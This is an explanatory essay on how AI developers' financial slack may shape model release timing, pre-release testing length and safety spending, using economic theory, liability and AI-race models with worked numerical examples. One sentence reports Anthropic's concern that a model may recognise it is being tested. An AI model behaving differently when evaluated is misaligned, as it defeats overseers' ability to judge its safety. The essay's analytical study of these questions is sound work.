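# How financial slack affects when AI developers release models and what they spend on safety

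## What financial slack is and how it could act on release and safety

Financial slack is the cash, credit and dependable income that a firm has beyond what it needs to meet its obligations, and that it can use without endangering its survival. The companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have very different amounts of it. Some get it mostly from investors, while others get it from large business customers, government contracts, or an older product that already earns well. It is an open question whether financial slack affects when a developer releases a new model or how much it spends on making the model safe.

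Financial slack could lead a developer to release a model later or earlier. A developer with spare money can afford to delay a launch by three months while testers look for dangerous behaviour, because it can still pay its staff. It can also afford to release early, sell the model for less than it costs to run, and cover the losses until it has an established customer base. No study seems to isolate the effect among AI developers, so any answer has to draw on economic theory, evidence from other industries, and the developers' own accounts and decisions.

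### Cushion or temptation

The idea of slack comes from the study of organizations. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, treats a firm as a coalition whose members stay as long as they get enough money or standing from it. The management scholar Osamu Suzuki, using the book's wording, defines slack as the gap between "the resources available to the organization" and the payments needed to keep the coalition together. By this definition, slack need not be cash. A firm that pays its engineers more than it would take to keep them also has slack, but that slack is harder to access.

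L. J. Bourgeois (1981), whose definition appears in *Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack*, called slack a "cushion of actual or potential resources" that lets an organization adjust to internal or external pressure, such as a delayed launch. It also lets the organization change strategy on its own initiative, for example by rushing into a new market before anyone else. The definition is therefore consistent with slack leading to either later or earlier releases, and it gives no reason to expect one over the other.

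Financial economists define slack more narrowly. Myers and Majluf (1984) define it as large holdings of cash or marketable securities, or the ability to borrow with no risk of default. In their model, managers know more about the firm than outside investors do and act for the existing shareholders. A firm with ample slack takes up every project worth more than it costs, but a firm without slack passes some up, because selling new shares to people who undervalue the firm can cost the existing shareholders more than the project brings in. Safety testing could be one of the projects passed up, since outsiders can hardly judge what another month of it is worth. But a lack of slack could also prevent an aggressive launch that managers believe in and investors do not.

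Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that spare cash lets managers grow a firm beyond the size that is best for its shareholders. Managers tend to want growth because a bigger firm gives them more power, their pay rises with sales, and they have more posts into which they can promote people. Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value, that is, every project whose future returns, discounted at the cost of capital, exceed its cost. Managers who have a lot of it can fund the next project without going to investors, who might refuse. One of his main examples was the oil industry after 1973. High prices brought in cash just as the industry needed to shrink, but oil companies kept exploring at returns below their cost of capital, and some bought retailers and mining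 companies. Jensen's remedy was debt, because managers can go back on a promise of future dividends, but lenders can take a firm that misses its payments to bankruptcy court.

Jensen's argument predicts that managers with spare cash will do more of what they themselves want, which does not necessarily mean spending less on safety. Jensen judges waste by the return to shareholders, and safety work may well count as waste by that standard. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the returns on its safety investments as unclear in the draft prospectus for its planned sale of shares, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Months of extra testing and an oversized training run could both be wasteful in this sense.

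Jensen also made an exception for fast-growing firms with large profitable projects and no free cash flow. These firms have to keep returning to investors, who can then regularly judge the managers and their plans. Independent AI developers resemble these firms more than they resemble the oil companies. But a developer that has just raised a very large sum doesn't need investors' approval again until it has spent the money, which weakens the exception. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the public version of the prospectus, that in mid-2026 Anthropic still had most of the capital it had ever raised.

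*Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* tries to reconcile the two traditions. It counts spending as waste only if the firm could have avoided it without reducing its output or its slack. By this measure, waste depends more on the mix of a firm's spare resources than on the amount, so a firm with little slack can be wasteful while one with plenty is not. This also makes it hard to judge an AI developer's slack from its cash total alone.

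### Four sources of money, and what a firm already owes

Cash is the most flexible form of slack and the easiest to measure. A firm's runway is how long its cash will last at its current rate of loss.

Secure revenue is income that customers have committed by contract or would find hard to withdraw. It can come from a multi-year government contract or from a captive market, meaning customers whom a firm can reach or keep with little competition because of an existing product, a bundle or a legal barrier. A developer keeps receiving this income while it holds back a new model.

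Usage-based revenue rises and falls with what customers do each month. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes called the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Two customers without long-term contracts accounted for nearly a quarter of it in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Usage also depends on the release schedule. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Usage-based revenue is therefore an unreliable source of funds during a delay, because the delay is likely to reduce it.

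Bourgeois used "potential" resources to mean access to new capital from lenders or investors. *Is Cash Negative Debt?* (Acharya, Almeida and Campello, 2005) models firms that find it hard to raise money and must choose between saving cash and paying down debt so that they can borrow later. In the model, saved cash protects firms against a shortfall of income, while spare borrowing capacity is better for securing investment when cash flow is high. If this applies to AI developers, a company that relies on its ability to raise money should find it easier to expand when things go well than to get through a long delay.

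Fixed commitments, the payments a firm must make whatever it earns, offset all of these. For AI developers, they are mainly minimum purchases of computing capacity. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that a developer must book much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic owes its largest cloud suppliers fixed sums "regardless of actual usage". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that slower growth than it expects could strain its liquidity, because its revenue depends on usage while its infrastructure costs are largely fixed.

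How much slack a firm gets from any source of money depends on what it has already committed to pay. Cash it owes to a supplier is not a buffer. Secure revenue counts as slack only where it exceeds the firm's bills, and usage-based revenue can fall while those bills stay the same. New lenders and investors will look at what the firm owes before they put in more money.

An invented example of two developers, Alder and Birch, shows how much this can matter. Each holds $12 billion in cash, takes in $1 billion a month from usage, and spends $0.4 billion a month on staff and other running costs. Alder rents computing capacity by the month for $0.6 billion, so it breaks even. Birch expects its next model to multiply its sales, and it has signed contracts to pay $2.1 billion a month for capacity whether or not it uses it.

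Now the testers at both firms ask for six more months with the new model. Customers drift to rivals during the wait, and revenue halves. Alder loses $0.5 billion a month, so it has a runway of two years, which it could extend by renting less capacity. Birch loses $2 billion a month, and its cash runs out just as the testers finish. It would have to raise money well before then, with falling sales and no new model to show. But Birch has already paid for its capacity, so the extra tests add almost nothing to its computing bill.

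Birch's contracts work much like debt in Jensen's account because they take future cash out of managers' control. Jensen saw this as discipline, but when a firm is considering holding back a model, it creates pressure to release.

### The release date, the testing and the budget

"Taking safety seriously" can refer to at least three outcomes, and slack may not affect them all in the same way. Release timing is when and to whom a developer makes a finished model available, including release to a few chosen customers and decisions to withhold a model altogether. Pre-release testing means checking the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before then, and the relevant measure here is how long the checks last. Safety spending is the money, staff and computing capacity a developer uses to find, reduce or contain harm from a model, including security against theft. Much of this spending is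 not tied to a particular launch.

A release can be late for reasons unrelated to safety. Training runs take weeks or months, and Anthropic warned investors that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A failed run delays the launch without adding any testing. Longer testing also doesn't always teach testers more. Anthropic described a model's potential to recognise that it is being tested as a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety, and extra weeks of testing may not fix that.

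Release timing and safety spending are separate outcomes, and a delay in training differs from a delay in release. OpenAI changed a release date when it held back a new model in September 2026 after poor results in safety evaluations, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Anthropic delayed the training of a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. That probably postpones a release as well, but there was no finished model to withhold or test. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research computing that went to safety, 6% in one sample week in July, measures spending rather than release timing. In a fast-growing firm, that share can fall even as safety spending rises. This would happen if slack doubled the whole research budget while the safety budget rose by half.

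### Five ways slack could act

The simplest effect is that a buffer removes the need for quick income. Each week of waiting has a cost of delay, which is the revenue and competitive position the developer loses by not releasing the model. Slack lets the developer survive that cost without reducing it. This should push release later and leave room for longer testing, with little direct effect on the safety budget. But it only works if the developer was hurrying because it was short of money. A developer may instead be practising preemption, which means acting early because being first is worth more to it than being ready, and extra cash does not remove that motive.

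Cash also covers the losses from an early release. The developer can give the model away or sell it below cost, repair faults after the launch, and compensate customers if something goes wrong. In this case, slack leads to earlier release and shorter testing. Safety spending could rise or fall, because some of the work may move to after release, as monitoring and fixes, rather than being cut.

Testing also costs money. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for finite computing capacity, money and skilled researchers. Slack eases that competition and so should raise safety spending. Its effect on the release date is unclear, since a developer with more machines can run the same tests in fewer weeks or more tests in the same time. Developers also need not use their spare resources for safety. *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and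 Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007) recounts the economist Edith Penrose's 1959 argument that firms look for uses for whatever they have already paid for, because using it costs them almost nothing more. A developer can use idle chips for a safety test one week and to train its next model the week after. Vanacker, Zahra and Collewaert note that scholars usually regard excess staff as harder to redeploy than other spare resources, so spending on safety staff, once they are hired, may last longer than spending on safety computing.

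A larger buffer also raises what the firm stands to lose. Owners of a company that is nearly out of money have little left at stake, so a risky release that might save it can look attractive. If the company has billions in reserve, they have money to lose from a lawsuit or the loss of customers, which pushes them towards later release, longer testing and more safety spending. But the same reserve makes an ordinary accident easier to survive, which weakens the fear of ruin. And if a catastrophe would do more damage than the whole firm is worth, another billion in the bank hardly changes the owners' incentives.

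Finally, slack frees managers from outside pressure, so its effect depends on what they choose to do with it. Cyert and March thought that slack pays for projects that a firm would refuse in leaner times but that have the support of a strong group inside the firm. That group could be a safety team or a product team. Pitelis guesses that slack goes into innovation when people inside the firm cooperate and rivalry between firms is intense, and that managers use it to reduce conflict inside the firm when people are at odds and rivalry is low. AI developers face intense rivalry, so his proposition would point towards new models, though he concedes that its central concepts are hard to measure. Suzuki calls the findings on whether slack makes firms take more risks with research and development "mixed and confusing".

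The decision will often come before the slack, although all of these mechanisms assume the reverse. Cyert and March wrote that "success tends to breed slack", and a developer that releases early and sells well ends up with more cash than one that waited. Firms also choose how much slack to keep, a point that Bourgeois made and *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* takes up. Managers' caution may therefore explain both large reserves and longer testing. Someone comparing rich developers with poor ones could then mistake the effects of an earlier launch or of the managers' caution for effects of money.

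## Models of a single developer deciding when to release

In a formal model, a researcher can vary a developer's cash and hold everything else fixed, which no comparison of real companies can do. The results depend on the model's assumptions, so formal models are most useful for showing which assumptions make slack lead to later release and which to earlier release. The models below include only one AI developer, and rivals matter only by increasing what that developer loses by delaying.

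### How long to test

This first model is simple, and its numbers are invented. A developer has finished an AI system and must choose how many months, t, to test it before release. Releasing it immediately would carry a probability p of one very harmful incident. Testers find and fix problems at a steady rate k, so after t months the probability has fallen to p·exp(−kt). With k = 1, each month of testing removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Each month of delay also costs the developer r.

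An incident does damage worth L. The developer must compensate the victims, but it can't pay out more than its assets, A. It therefore bears min(L, A), the smaller of the two amounts, and its total expected cost is

r·t + p·exp(−kt)·min(L, A)

The developer should keep testing for as long as a little more testing saves more in expected damages than it costs in delay. The saving per month, at time t, is k·p·exp(−kt)·min(L, A), and the cost is r. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the best length of testing:

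t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p·min(L, A)/r)

If the logarithm is negative, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, and t* is zero.

Now let k = 1, p = 0.1 and L = $100 billion.

| Developer's assets | Cost of delay per month | Months of testing | Chance of an incident after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 0 | 10% |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | 0.7 | 5% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 2.3 | 1% |
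| $100 billion | $5 billion | 0.7 | 5% |

A developer with more cash tests for longer because it has more to lose. Each doubling of assets adds 0.7 months of testing, so going from $50 billion to $100 billion adds the same amount as going from $20 billion to $40 billion. Beyond $100 billion, more cash adds no testing time because the developer can already pay for all of the damage.

Revenue that depends on new models shortens testing, because it raises the cost of delay. If a developer's assets and cost of delay both grow fivefold, it tests for exactly as long as before, as the second and fourth rows of the table show. Slack from investors, or from an older product whose sales don't depend on new releases, raises A and doesn't change r. Sales of the newest model raise r immediately but add to A only as profits build up, so testing time depends heavily on the share of revenue that comes from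 recent models.

The probability p is the developer's own estimate. If managers at the $100 billion developer put the chance of an incident at 2% when it is 10%, they stop testing after 0.7 months, as they would if the developer had lost four fifths of its assets.

The steady rate k is probably the least realistic part of the model, since testers are likely to find the easy problems first. If they worked at a fifth of the speed (k = 0.2), the $100 billion developer would test for about 3.5 months and the $20 billion developer would not test at all. Assets matter more when testing is slow, at least until testers have found everything they can. After that, another month of testing is not worthwhile, however much cash the developer has.

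### When the cash runs out first

The formula leaves out whether the developer can pay its bills while it waits. If the developer holds C in cash and loses b a month during the delay, its runway is C/b months, and it will test for t* months or until its runway ends, whichever comes first.

The monthly loss b can be much larger than the cost of delay r, because b includes the developer's fixed commitments. A developer also has assets other than cash, such as data centres and shares in other companies. Victims could claim these, but the developer can't pay salaries with them.

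The runway rarely cuts testing short for a developer that holds all its assets in cash. The $20 billion developer wants 0.7 months of testing, and it would have to lose about $29 billion a month before its runway became shorter than that. The runway can cut testing short when most of a developer's wealth is tied up. For example, a developer with assets of $100 billion but only $3 billion in cash, losing $2 billion a month while it waits, would like to test for 2.3 months but would have to release after 1.5, when the chance of an incident is still 2.2%. Another $1.6 billion in cash would let it finish testing, and any cash beyond that would have no further effect through the runway.

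So a fairly small sum can add most of a month here, while giving the developer more to lose takes tens of billions to have the same effect. However, a developer with $97 billion of other assets could normally borrow $1.6 billion, so the runway matters most to a developer that can't borrow, perhaps because outsiders undervalue the company, as in Myers and Majluf's model.

### Releasing at a loss

Slack can also bring release forward. The simplest case is a new model that costs more to run than customers pay for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that serving customers costs $10 for every $6 of revenue, and that better chips and software halve the cost every four months. After t months the cost is 10·2^(−t/4) dollars, which falls to $6 when t = 4·log₂(10/6), or just under three months. A developer that has no cash and can't borrow must wait until then to release, because it can't cover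 a loss.

A developer with cash can release a model before its monthly revenue covers its costs. Its losses up to that point total about $5.40 for every $6 of monthly revenue, so with sales of $600 million a month it needs about $540 million. It earns this back about six and a half months after launch. But it could serve the same customers without any loss if it waited three months, so it still needs a reason to release early. One might be that customers tend to stay with the first product they adopt.

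The developer without cash can't afford to sell for three months, so delay costs it nothing during that time. If its testers use those months, the chance of an incident falls from 10% to about 0.5%, which is lower than in any row of the table. The poorest developer could then release the safest system even if it didn't care about safety. But a developer with nothing to lose also has little reason to pay testers while it waits.

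### The judgment-proof problem

The limit on what the developer pays comes from the economics of accident law. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) called a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full the damages for which it is liable. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. In Shavell's running example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

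In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The efficient level minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss to victims. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for any accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care. Above some level of assets they take some care, and more as their assets grow. The testing model is a special case of this argument in which care is months of testing, so it produces the same pattern.

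Limited assets also affect whether the developer releases the system. The $20 billion developer expects to lose $0.7 billion to delay and $1 billion to damages, so it will release any system that earns it more than $1.7 billion. The expected damage to victims from that release, however, is $5 billion. The $100 billion developer faces an expected cost of $3.3 billion. If the system would earn $2 billion, the poorer developer would release it and the richer one would not.

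Slack matters less under a negligence rule, where injurers pay only if they took too little care. Shavell explains that proper care removes liability altogether under this rule, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. Suppose courts in the invented example require 2.3 months of testing, which costs the developer $2.3 billion in delay. A developer with $20 billion in assets would still find it cheaper to test for 0.7 months and risk being sued. With about $37 billion or more, it would find it cheaper to test for the full 2.3 months. Under strict liability, it would need $100 billion before it tested that long. But courts can apply a negligence rule only if they know how much testing is enough.

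Shavell assumed, mainly for convenience, that care takes effort and not money. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson 2002) follows a 1990 paper by Beard in dropping that assumption. If an accident would bankrupt the injurer, money already spent on care is money victims can't collect, so a dollar of care effectively costs the injurer only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. Care still rises with assets at first, but it can exceed the efficient level and then fall back once the injurer can pay in full, and over the range where it falls, a developer with more slack would test less.

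Delay uses up a developer's assets, so the objection also applies to the testing model. It makes little difference there, because the discount is only as large as the chance of an incident. With a starting chance of 10%, the $20 billion developer tests for 0.71 months instead of 0.69, and no developer overshoots by as much as half a day. The effect would be larger for a developer that thought an incident likely.

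Insurance could make a developer's own slack less important, but a developer with few assets has little reason to buy it. A person with $30,000 in assets who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell found that injurers then take efficient care if insurers can observe what they do and set premiums accordingly, but that fully insured injurers take no care if insurers cannot. A government could also require a minimum level of assets, which amounts to requiring slack. But Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep out some parties with low assets whose activities are worth having.

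Shavell's result is directly about the effect of assets, and it holds until the injurer can pay for all the harm. But it covers only assets that victims can reach. Miceli and Segerson note that firms may be able to arrange their corporate structure to shield assets from liability. A parent company's cash would then pay the developer's bills during a delay without giving the developer more to lose.

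### Testing on a few users first

Unlike the testing model, which treats the chance of harm as known, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) assumes that nobody knows how harmful a new algorithm is and that releasing it is the way to find out. A developer without competitors faces N identical households over two periods. In the first period, it can sell to all of them or run a beta test, selling to only a few. In the second, having learned something about the harm, it sells to everyone or withdraws the product. The paper assumes that the developer can fully reverse a release, which is doubtful for the most serious harms.

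Some of the harm falls on users, which lowers the price they are willing to pay. The rest falls on everyone, as when social media polarises an electorate, and the developer bears only its own share as a member of the public. The developer therefore compares the price of each sale with the harm to itself, whereas a planner acting for society would compare the price with the harm to everyone, which is N + 1 times as large.

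In the 2023 version, even a tiny test reveals as much as a full launch. The developer therefore tests only when it expects selling to everyone in the first period to leave it worse off. The planner would test across a wide middle range of risk where the developer launches straight away.

Without regulation, cash has no effect on the developer's choices, because the developer weighs its income against the harm it suffers itself, and a gift of $10 billion would change neither. Cash matters once a government charges the developer for the harm it does to others. If the developer pays for all of that harm, and everyone has the same beliefs about the risk, the developer makes the same choices as the planner. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles consider full liability impossible to enforce, so they also study a charge that can't exceed the developer's revenue in each period. Under that limit, the developer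 may skip the beta test and release the model immediately.

Their limit leaves the developer's savings untouched, but they are easy to add. Suppose a launch to everyone would bring in $10 billion, which is also what it is worth to users, and has a 10% chance of doing $150 billion of damage. The expected damage is $15 billion, so the planner would test first. A developer that can lose only its revenue expects to pay $1 billion, so it launches. If the government could also take its savings, the developer would expect to pay a tenth of its revenue and savings combined. It would still launch with $50 billion in savings and would test first only with more than $90 billion. Slack leads to more testing here for the same reason as in Shavell's model, but only when the developer has a very large amount of it.

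In a later version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assume that larger tests are more likely to reveal the harm and that developers are more optimistic about the risk than society is. The most optimistic developer believes that its product won't harm others, so it launches immediately. Putting more of its savings at risk wouldn't stop it, because it doesn't expect to lose them. Charging developers for the damage they actually cause doesn't work well on optimists either. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator who can't observe developers' beliefs should limit the size of the first release and then approve or block the full release.

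Neither version includes bills that the developer must pay to survive, which can force it to launch widely when it only wanted to run a test. Suppose a developer charges $100 per user and wants to test on a million people, which would bring in $100 million, but owes $1 billion at the end of the first period. If it has $900 million in cash, it can keep to its plan, but if it has only $200 million, it has to sell to eight million people. In the second case, a regulator who limited it to one million users would bankrupt it. Slack therefore also affects which developers can survive the kind of regulation the economists recommend.

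### Customers who pay for a safer model

In the testing model, revenue gives a developer a reason to hurry, but it can also be a reason to make a system safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about a cancellation, it is the agency that loses its reputation.

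The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can then add their own safety training before they compete for travellers. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Agencies will pay more for a safer model, so the provider recovers some of its safety spending even though it bears none of the accident costs.

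The agencies keep part of the gain from the provider's safety training when they bargain over fees, so the provider may spend less on it than would be best for the industry as a whole. The provider spends more when it has more bargaining power or more customers, since all of its customers benefit from the same training. It spends less when safety data is expensive.

Tsoy's result does not depend on how much cash the provider has, and it implies that slack has no effect on safety spending. If someone gave the provider $10 billion, its profit would rise by the same amount whatever it spent on safety, so its best choice would stay the same.

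This holds only if the provider can pay for the training before the fees arrive. Suppose the best amount to spend on safety is $300 million, but the provider has $200 million and can't borrow. The next $100 million it receives will go to safety, but any money after that won't.

Cash might also give the provider more bargaining power, since a provider that can wait has less need to accept a low fee. This is a conjecture, because Tsoy takes bargaining power as given. In his model, if safety training transfers only moderately well to the agencies' own tasks (ρ = 1/2), doubling the provider's bargaining power would quadruple the amount of safety data it uses, as long as the agencies still do some training themselves.

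But in that case the extra training would not reduce accidents, because the agencies would cut back their own training enough to cancel it out. Accidents would become rarer only if the provider did so much training that the agencies stopped theirs altogether. A developer can therefore spend more on safety without making its customers' products any safer.

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents too. If a regulator only moves some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the fees rise and safety spending stays the same. New liability gives both sides more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the product less profitable, which Tsoy says limits their ability to invest. In the model, lower profitability reduces investment because the agencies sell less, and safety training pays off less when sales are lower. Nobody in the model runs short of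 money, so this is not an effect of financial slack.

Tsoy considers only ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks, and his provider doesn't choose a release date. But higher fees for safer models are easy to add to the testing model. Suppose the ordinary errors of an untested system would cost customers $4 billion, testers remove these errors at the same rate as before, and the developer receives half of what customers save through higher fees. With a delay cost of $1 billion a month, even a developer with no assets would now test for 0.7 months, the same as the developer with $20 billion in the table. It loses the money through lower fees instead of a court judgment, so having no assets doesn't protect it. This works only if customers can tell how well the developer has tested the system. Otherwise, they will pay the same for an untested one.

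## Models of developers racing each other

In models of a race, unlike models of a single developer, each developer's best choice depends on what the others choose, so extra money for one developer can change how all of them behave. It therefore matters whether a developer has a lot of slack in absolute terms or just more than its rivals.

### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that are each trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

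A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a working system first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival's win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·s. The second team therefore gains by cutting its precautions whenever

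s − Δ > (1 − e)·s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

While the leader's safety is above Δ/e, the second team will undercut it, and the leader will cut its own precautions to get back in front. This stops when the leader's safety falls to Δ/e. If the lead Δ is at least e, the second team never gains from undercutting, and the leader can be completely safe. The leader's safety is therefore min(1, Δ/e), as in the paper.

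With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could still win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, but that would be worth slightly less to it than letting the leader win, which is worth 0.2 (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to try. With a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety level would be 0.8.

More teams make the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formula gives a 42% chance of disaster for two teams and 67% for five. With e = 1, the chances rise to 67% and 83%.

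The model describes one race with one winner, so it fits a single decisive breakthrough better than it fits companies that release a new AI system every few months.

### Money for one team or for all

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include cash or budgets, so financial slack would have to act through capability or enmity. This is an inference, but in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which extends the same model, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) say that capability reflects a firm's "talent, money, and other resources".

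Again with e = 0.5, if the leader gets the money and its lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4, its safety doubles. If the second team gets the money and the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. When the two teams are level, safety is zero. If the second team got even more money, it would take the lead, and safety would rise again as that lead grew.

If every team's capability rises by the same amount, the lead and safety don't change, so only relative slack matters. But equal sums of money may not raise capability equally. Suppose each doubling of a team's budget adds 0.2 to its capability, and the leader has $20 billion while the second team has $10 billion. The lead is 0.2 and the leader's safety is 0.4. If investors give each team another $20 billion, the leader goes from having twice as much money as its rival to having a third more. Its lead shrinks to 0.08 and its safety to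 0.17. An investment boom could therefore make the race more dangerous even if every developer raised the same amount. If investors doubled both budgets instead, the lead would stay at 0.2.

Slack might also reduce enmity. A developer that would go bankrupt if a rival won has more to fear from losing than one with a profitable older business. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, but the derivation above uses only the second team's, since that team decides whether to undercut. Money for a desperate second team would therefore lower the leader's safety by shrinking the lead, but raise it by reducing the second team's enmity. If the money cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.15 and that team's enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. Absolute slack matters for enmity, because all the teams could become less desperate at once.

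Rivals may also learn how strong a developer is when it raises money publicly. In the example with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. Sharing this information therefore reduces the danger in this example, but increases it when enmity is at its maximum and μ is higher. The race is safest when no team knows even its own capability.

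### Cheaper computing power and the safety tax

Capability is a matter of luck in *Racing to the Precipice*. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have developers buy it instead. (This is Mckay Jensen, not the Jensen who wrote about free cash flow.) Each developer buys computing power at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B·X_p^β

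safety: s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power used for each purpose. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how strongly results respond to more computing power. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. A high θ means a high "safety tax", the extra resources needed to build a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means four to one, or an 80% chance.

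A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a lead makes winning more likely but not certain. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, while in a second version only the winner can. A disaster wipes out the prize and causes every developer a further loss. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of parameter values. They describe their claims as robust observations, not proofs.

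In their first result, two identical developers pay the same price for computing power. If the price falls, both buy more, and whether this makes them safer depends on θ. When a developer doubles the computing power it uses for each purpose, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster falls to 74%. With θ = 0.5, it rises to 83%. In this model, a price cut can therefore change safety even if it doesn't change the developers' relative positions.

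Unless θ is low, a modest discount for only one developer reduces safety. But a large enough discount makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can put its cheap computing power into safety. This assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If better performance is valuable in itself, the winner still has a reason to spend on it.

Jensen and colleagues also consider a leader that gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing power. If θ is high, halving the price of computing power for the rival reduces safety, because it brings the two closer and both cut precautions to compete. Halving the leader's price does less harm, but giving no discount is safest. When θ is somewhat lower, the best policy is a discount for the leader alone.

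Helping the laggard is better than helping the leader if θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster. A discount for the leader would leave the laggard further behind and push it to spend less on safety, and an accident at the laggard counts as much as one at the leader.

In this model, money clearly does more good in the hands of the more careful developer only if the other developer thinks safety is extremely easy to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. When their beliefs differ less, it can be safer to help the less careful one. Jensen and colleagues find something similar when one developer expects to lose more from a disaster. If the careful developer gets the discount, its rival cuts corners to keep up, whereas a careless developer with an advantage is under less pressure, and its careful rival gives up less safety to compete. They note that this doesn't apply to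 a developer that cares only about safety.

In this model, computing power has a price but developers have no budget limit. They can buy as much as they want, so extra cash alone changes nothing, as in Tsoy's model. Slack matters only under a further assumption. One possibility is that richer developers pay less per unit because they can commit to large contracts. Another is that some developers can't afford all the computing power they want. Such a developer behaves as though the price were higher, and extra cash works like a discount until the developer can buy everything it wants. If either assumption holds, moderate slack for a laggard could reduce safety in the cases where a discount on computing power would.

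### Racing for the release date

Neither of these models includes a release date. In Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), two developers each choose when to release a system. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi calls it preliminary and incomplete.

In Qi's model, a system improves the longer its developer works on it, with diminishing returns. Qi assumes that a better system also does less harm, which makes later release safer. This assumption would be wrong if the extra months mainly made the system more capable of doing damage. The first developer to release gets a larger share of the market, and both developers value later income less than earlier income.

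In Qi's main example, the first developer gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. Quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), with a maximum of 1, and the discount rate is 10%. Qi doesn't specify the unit of time, so treating it as years is an assumption. A developer without a rival would release after about 29 months, at 91% of maximum quality.

With a rival, each developer compares going first with waiting until month 29 and taking the smaller share. Waiting is worth 0.215. Going first becomes equally attractive when

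0.7·e^(−0.1t)·(1 − e^(−t)) = 0.215

which gives t = 0.38 years, or 4.6 months. By then, quality is only 32% of the maximum. A developer that held out for longer would risk losing the larger share to its rival. The best date for society in this example is just under 32 months, so almost all of the hurry comes from the race and very little from the developers' indifference to harm.

Qi concludes that both developers release at that early date and uses this to explain why new models tend to launch close together. But the example doesn't support this conclusion. If both released after 4.6 months, they would split the market and each earn about 0.15, so one of them would do better to wait and earn 0.215. The model instead implies one very early release and another about two years later.

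Qi also claims that more competitors make the race worse. In the model, the first developer to release still gets 70% of the market, and all the others share the remaining 30%. Each additional competitor makes releasing later less attractive, so the first release comes at 4.6 months with two developers, 2.0 months with three and 1.3 months with four.

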